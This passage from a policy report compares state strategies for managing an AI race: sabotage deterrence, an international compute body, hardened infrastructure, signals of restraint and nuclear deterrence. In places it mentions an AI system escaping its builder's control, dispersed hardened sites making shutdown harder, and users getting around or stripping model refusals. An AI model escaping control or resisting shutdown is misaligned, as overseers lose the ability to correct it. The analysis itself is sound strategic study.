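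Sabotage suits a speed limit in one way, because the delay it causes, usually seen as too weak a result, is the natural penalty for going too fast. If a laboratory gained a month by cheating, its rival could in principle set it back a month. In practice, attackers can't control the damage that precisely or measure it reliably afterwards, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites showed.

A single violation would also be too small to justify an attack. If a new model makes research 6 percent faster, using it 30 days early gains less than two days of research. A government could not credibly threaten to attack a datacenter over that, although it might over years of violations or the expulsion of inspectors. Milder penalties would be more credible for ordinary cheating. For example, a state that controlled part of the chip supply could withhold deliveries, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol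 restricted trade.

### Joining sabotage to an international body

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes combining the threat of sabotage with central control of AI chips. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few secure sites. Members would use the AI developed there for approved purposes. AI research above a certain amount of computing power would be legal only under the organisation's supervision, and that limit would fall as algorithms improved.

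Multi-Sovereign MAIM (MS-MAIM) is the enforcement side of the plan. The IOCCR could punish a violation by cutting a member off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from general computing power. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could also act together to shut down the chips remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could attack a facility with missiles, and even a captured or corrupt IOCCR could not stop it. The facilities would be far from cities to limit deaths.

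The plan offers a clearer line than a level of automation does, because a datacenter is either under the organisation's supervision or not. Governments could recognise a large unsupervised datacenter as a violation without measuring what its AIs were doing. They could also adjust the limits inside the supervised sites as the danger grew, without threatening war each time.

That clarity would fade if algorithms kept improving at the present rate. With a tenfold gain every year, a limit that began at 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 10 after three years. Scher found that inspectors can't reliably detect every cluster that small. Supervising most research might slow the improvement of algorithms elsewhere, but a few skilled people with a stolen model could still make progress.

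Getting the leading states to join may be harder. They would have to hand over their main advantage to an organisation in which a minority could shut down their research, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. The proposal allows for a higher voting threshold, even above half, but that would make it easier for a large group of states to protect a dangerous project. The proposal suggests that France, the United Kingdom and the European Union form an early coalition, announce what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene, and press others to join. This coalition would need a believable threat before it had the inspections and off-switches meant to make intervention safe. And if a powerful member later seized the chips on its own territory and disabled the off-switches, the others' remaining option would be missile strikes against a state that might have nuclear weapons.

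## Strategies that drop the threat of sabotage

Even the plan for an international body relies on missile strikes as a last resort. Several researchers would prefer to drop threats against AI projects altogether. They would protect the projects so that attacking them would be pointless, or reassure the state that is behind so that it sees no need to attack. Most would still keep ordinary military retaliation in reserve.

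### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage could encourage the race it is supposed to prevent, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike. He and his RAND colleagues also warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In February 2026 he proposed an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, which has four parts.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He wants the pledges as a base for further steps, such as working together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also limit its use of new AI capabilities so that other countries don't come to expect subjugation.

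Under Mazarr's plan, the United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on AI programmes in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to trace attacks. MAIM needs good intelligence too, but mistakes would be less dangerous under this plan because no attack would depend on this intelligence.

*Keeping pace.* The United States would invest enough in developing and using AI to avoid ever falling decisively behind. A government that feels secure has less reason to do something desperate. But this part fits poorly with reassurance, because a government unsure of its position will invest a little extra to be safe, and its rival may see that as racing.

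Mazarr considers *resilience* the most important part of the strategy. It includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, as well as much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, training for the public, and work on keeping AI systems under control. Another RAND publication argues that such measures help a country compete, because its gains from AI depend on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption.

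Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because it was the ability to retaliate that kept the peace. He therefore wants both countries to keep many ways of retaliating against an attack made possible by AI. This avoids a central difficulty of gradual danger, because an attack is usually a distinct event, and a government can threaten to punish it without deciding how much research is too much.

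### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer a related plan for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The plan is meant to keep the country out of disaster however the race to AGI goes, and to leave its leaders as many options as possible. It does not try to win the race or slow it down. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still fight back.

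The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), by an anonymous reviewer, lists the assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller think a sprint to AGI depends on. The United States must reach AGI first, the benefits must come quickly and persist, rivals must not attack, and society must cope with the disruption. Each assumption may be plausible, but five independent assumptions that each had an 80 percent chance of being true would have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true.

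The strategy is to protect the AI industry and to develop defences against whatever weapons a rival builds with AI. Protecting the industry means hardening its facilities, spreading them out, duplicating what is essential and guarding key staff. According to the reviewer, a new Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI would help the government respond quickly.

Protection is deterrence by denial, this time aimed at the saboteur. Suppose a rival values stopping a project at 100 units. It would lose 30 units by launching a missile strike, mostly through retaliation, and 1 unit by launching a cyberattack. If protection cuts the chance of success from 50 to 10 percent for both, the missile strike is no longer worthwhile, but the cyberattack still is. To deter the cyberattack, protection would have to cut its chance of success below 1 percent.

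Mueller makes this point about cheap attacks in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He adds that a state pays for most protection in advance, and that an attacker can then choose whatever is left unprotected. Private companies may also resist measures that make them less efficient. He therefore recommends getting better at identifying covert attackers, which makes retaliation more believable and threatens only those who have attacked.

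Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The best known was the protection of retaliatory forces. In the early 1950s, much of the American deterrent was bombers parked on a few airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. Later the superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so neither could hope to disarm the other by striking first.

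### Whether protection calms a rival or alarms it

During the Cold War, governments thought it safer to protect missiles than cities, because a country whose cities were safe could attack without fearing retaliation. This was part of the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which MAIM's proponents cite as a model for leaving datacenters unfortified.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether a datacenter is more like a missile silo or a city. Frelinger and Mueller hope that protecting a datacenter that helps a country defend itself will remove a temptation to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that if a datacenter is about to produce a superintelligence that could dominate other states, protecting it will remove the only thing restraining its owner. The same datacenter could be used for both purposes, and a rival would struggle to tell which one it was serving.

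*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post presenting MAIM, recommends openness about what happens in datacenters. Concealing and dispersing datacenters, as Mazarr suggests, would work against that openness. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, goes further in favour of vulnerability. It recommends a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

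Mueller recognises the conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he points out that most ways of protecting an AI industry add little to a country's power to attack. He also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

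The timing of fortification also matters. If a rival expects fortification to cut its chance of stopping a project from 50 to 10 percent, it has a reason to attack before the work is finished, as in a preventive war. In the two-period model described earlier, that fall would make an attack unavoidable if the future were weighted four times as heavily as the present. If the two were weighted equally, no fall from 50 percent would make an attack unavoidable. So it is safest to fortify early, before governments think the future depends on AI. A slow start would give them time to do this, though they would also see less reason to pay for it.

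Protection against attack does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its builder's control. It could make this risk worse, because a system that runs in many hardened sites with their own power supplies is harder to shut down. Mazarr's broader programme does include work on alignment and control, but the pledges he proposes would require a government to leave a reckless foreign project alone. Someone who fears loss of control more than domination has little reason to accept that.

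### How a leading state could show restraint

A state that expects to gain overwhelming power could try to prove that it won't use that power to destroy other states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They argue that governments should compare this strategy with the others, but don't claim that it is the best.

In a model adapted from Fearon's work on signalling, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a costly signal of restraint, and the rival decides whether to attack. If there is no attack, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Simply spending money on a signal doesn't prove restraint in this model, because an aggressive government would pay as readily as a restrained one. Avoiding war now gives the aggressive government the chance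 to dominate later.

A signal is more useful if the leader is penalized only for breaking its promise. Even then, the penalty must be at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination, which could be enormous. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may corrupt existing ones. If the rival would lose 20 units from war and 100 from subjugation, it will refrain from war only while it thinks the chance of subjugation is at most 20 percent.

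| Measure | Why it might reassure | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular diplomacy | Breaking them would damage the leader's reputation | Voters may not care about promises to an adversary, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion |
| Respect for sovereignty in AI models' written rules | The models should refuse to help subjugate a country | Users can often get around refusals, and someone with the weights can cheaply undo them |
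| Officials with a record of restraint | They have shown that they value other states' sovereignty | They can leave office or change their minds |
| More congressional control of first strikes and covert action | More people could object in time | Presidents have found ways around such limits |
| Valuable assets held by a third party | The leader would lose them if it attacked | It might not miss them, or might take them back by force |
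| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They would be useless for a first strike | The owner could fake an attack or build other weapons |
| Automatic disabling of key assets after a first strike | Nobody would have to decide to punish the leader | An enemy could trigger it falsely, and the owner could build replacements |

Patell and Guest consider the last three measures speculative. The others are more practical but weaker. For example, a bill introduced in 2014 would have had presidents consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a one-day attack by autonomous weapons.

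One form of escrow would place American AI chips in a country the United States didn't control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This would be more convincing than a promise, but it is the opposite of Rideout, since the United States would deliberately leave part of its computing power exposed.

The measures look more promising if the rival is unsure which state, if any, will gain a decisive advantage from AI, because they can then prevent a war without fully convincing it that the United States would show restraint. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give any state such an advantage, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it. The chance that the United States could subjugate the rival is then 25 percent. If the rival is sure that the United States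 would do so, the danger exceeds the 20 percent limit in the example above, and the rival attacks. If several weak measures together persuade it that there is only a 50 percent chance the United States would do so, the danger falls to 12.5 percent and it holds back.

### Nuclear weapons as insurance

Promises matter less if the leading state couldn't conquer its rival anyway. Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AGI will not undo how nuclear weapons changed international politics. Before 1945 an invader had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its cities, but a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but its arsenal makes it very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, explosive economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power take over another.

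Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker side that cares more about the outcome, such as a state fighting for its survival, can outbid a stronger one.

Fearon considers ways AGI might cancel the protection that nuclear weapons provide, and finds an answer to most of them. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal. If it made missile defence perfect, a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals and leaders.

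Some of these remedies are alarming. If nuclear powers hid bombs in one another's ports, they might be safe from conquest but much more exposed to accidents and theft. Fearon acknowledges that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers. His argument also does little to reassure countries without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help a state seize less vital territory even from a nuclear power.

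The sabotage formula from the start of the report shows how much Fearon's argument would change the motive for sabotage. Suppose sabotage works half the time and brings the attacker 30 units of harm, while domination and loss of control would each bring it 100. The expected benefit of sabotage is 50, so the attacker goes ahead. If nuclear weapons reduce the harm of domination to 20, and the chance of loss of control is 20 percent, the benefit falls to 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 18, and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. But if the chance of loss of control is 60 percent, the benefit is 34 and sabotage is worthwhile again. Fearon says he has no considered view on the threat from AIs that act on their own.

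### If progress is gradual and then accelerates

All of these strategies are easier to carry out while progress is slow. If AI research then speeds up sharply, Resilient Equilibrium is likely to fail first, because it depends on neither country falling far behind. A six-month lag would soon become an enormous capability gap, and the trailing state would have to keep its promise not to attack when it was most tempted to break it. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could upset his argument, but smooth acceleration could also upset it, and with less warning.

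Demonstrated restraint would instead weaken because the assets held in escrow would shrink relative to a growing economy. If the United States deposited assets worth 5 percent of its annual output and its economy then doubled every year, after three years the assets would be worth about 0.6 percent of annual output. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government on the verge of world domination seems unlikely to give that up for the sake of artefacts.

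Rideout would partly fail, because new defences might arrive too late, though hardened and duplicated datacenters would still be difficult to destroy. If a defence takes a year to build and research runs at ten times its old pace, the rival makes ten years' worth of progress in the meantime. The anonymous reviewer objects that riding out such a transition may only postpone a country's irrelevance. AI could help design defences faster, but factories would still need time to produce them and armed forces would need time to adopt them.

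Nuclear deterrence would probably last longest, because a state that falls behind its rival needs only to remain able to destroy a few of the rival's cities. Fearon's remedies still take time, so deterrence could fail if the rival's AI found ways to disarm the state faster than the state could respond.

Governments may not know in advance which kind of progress they face. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* warns that a state might overreact to a lead that will soon disappear, or ignore one that has begun to reinforce itself. A later RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", is meant to prepare for either case. Under this plan, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 473*, the United States would spend money now on AI safety, technology for verifying agreements and emergency plans, so that it could choose its course later. The disadvantage is that rivals would not know which course it would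 choose, and might suspect that sabotage was still an option.
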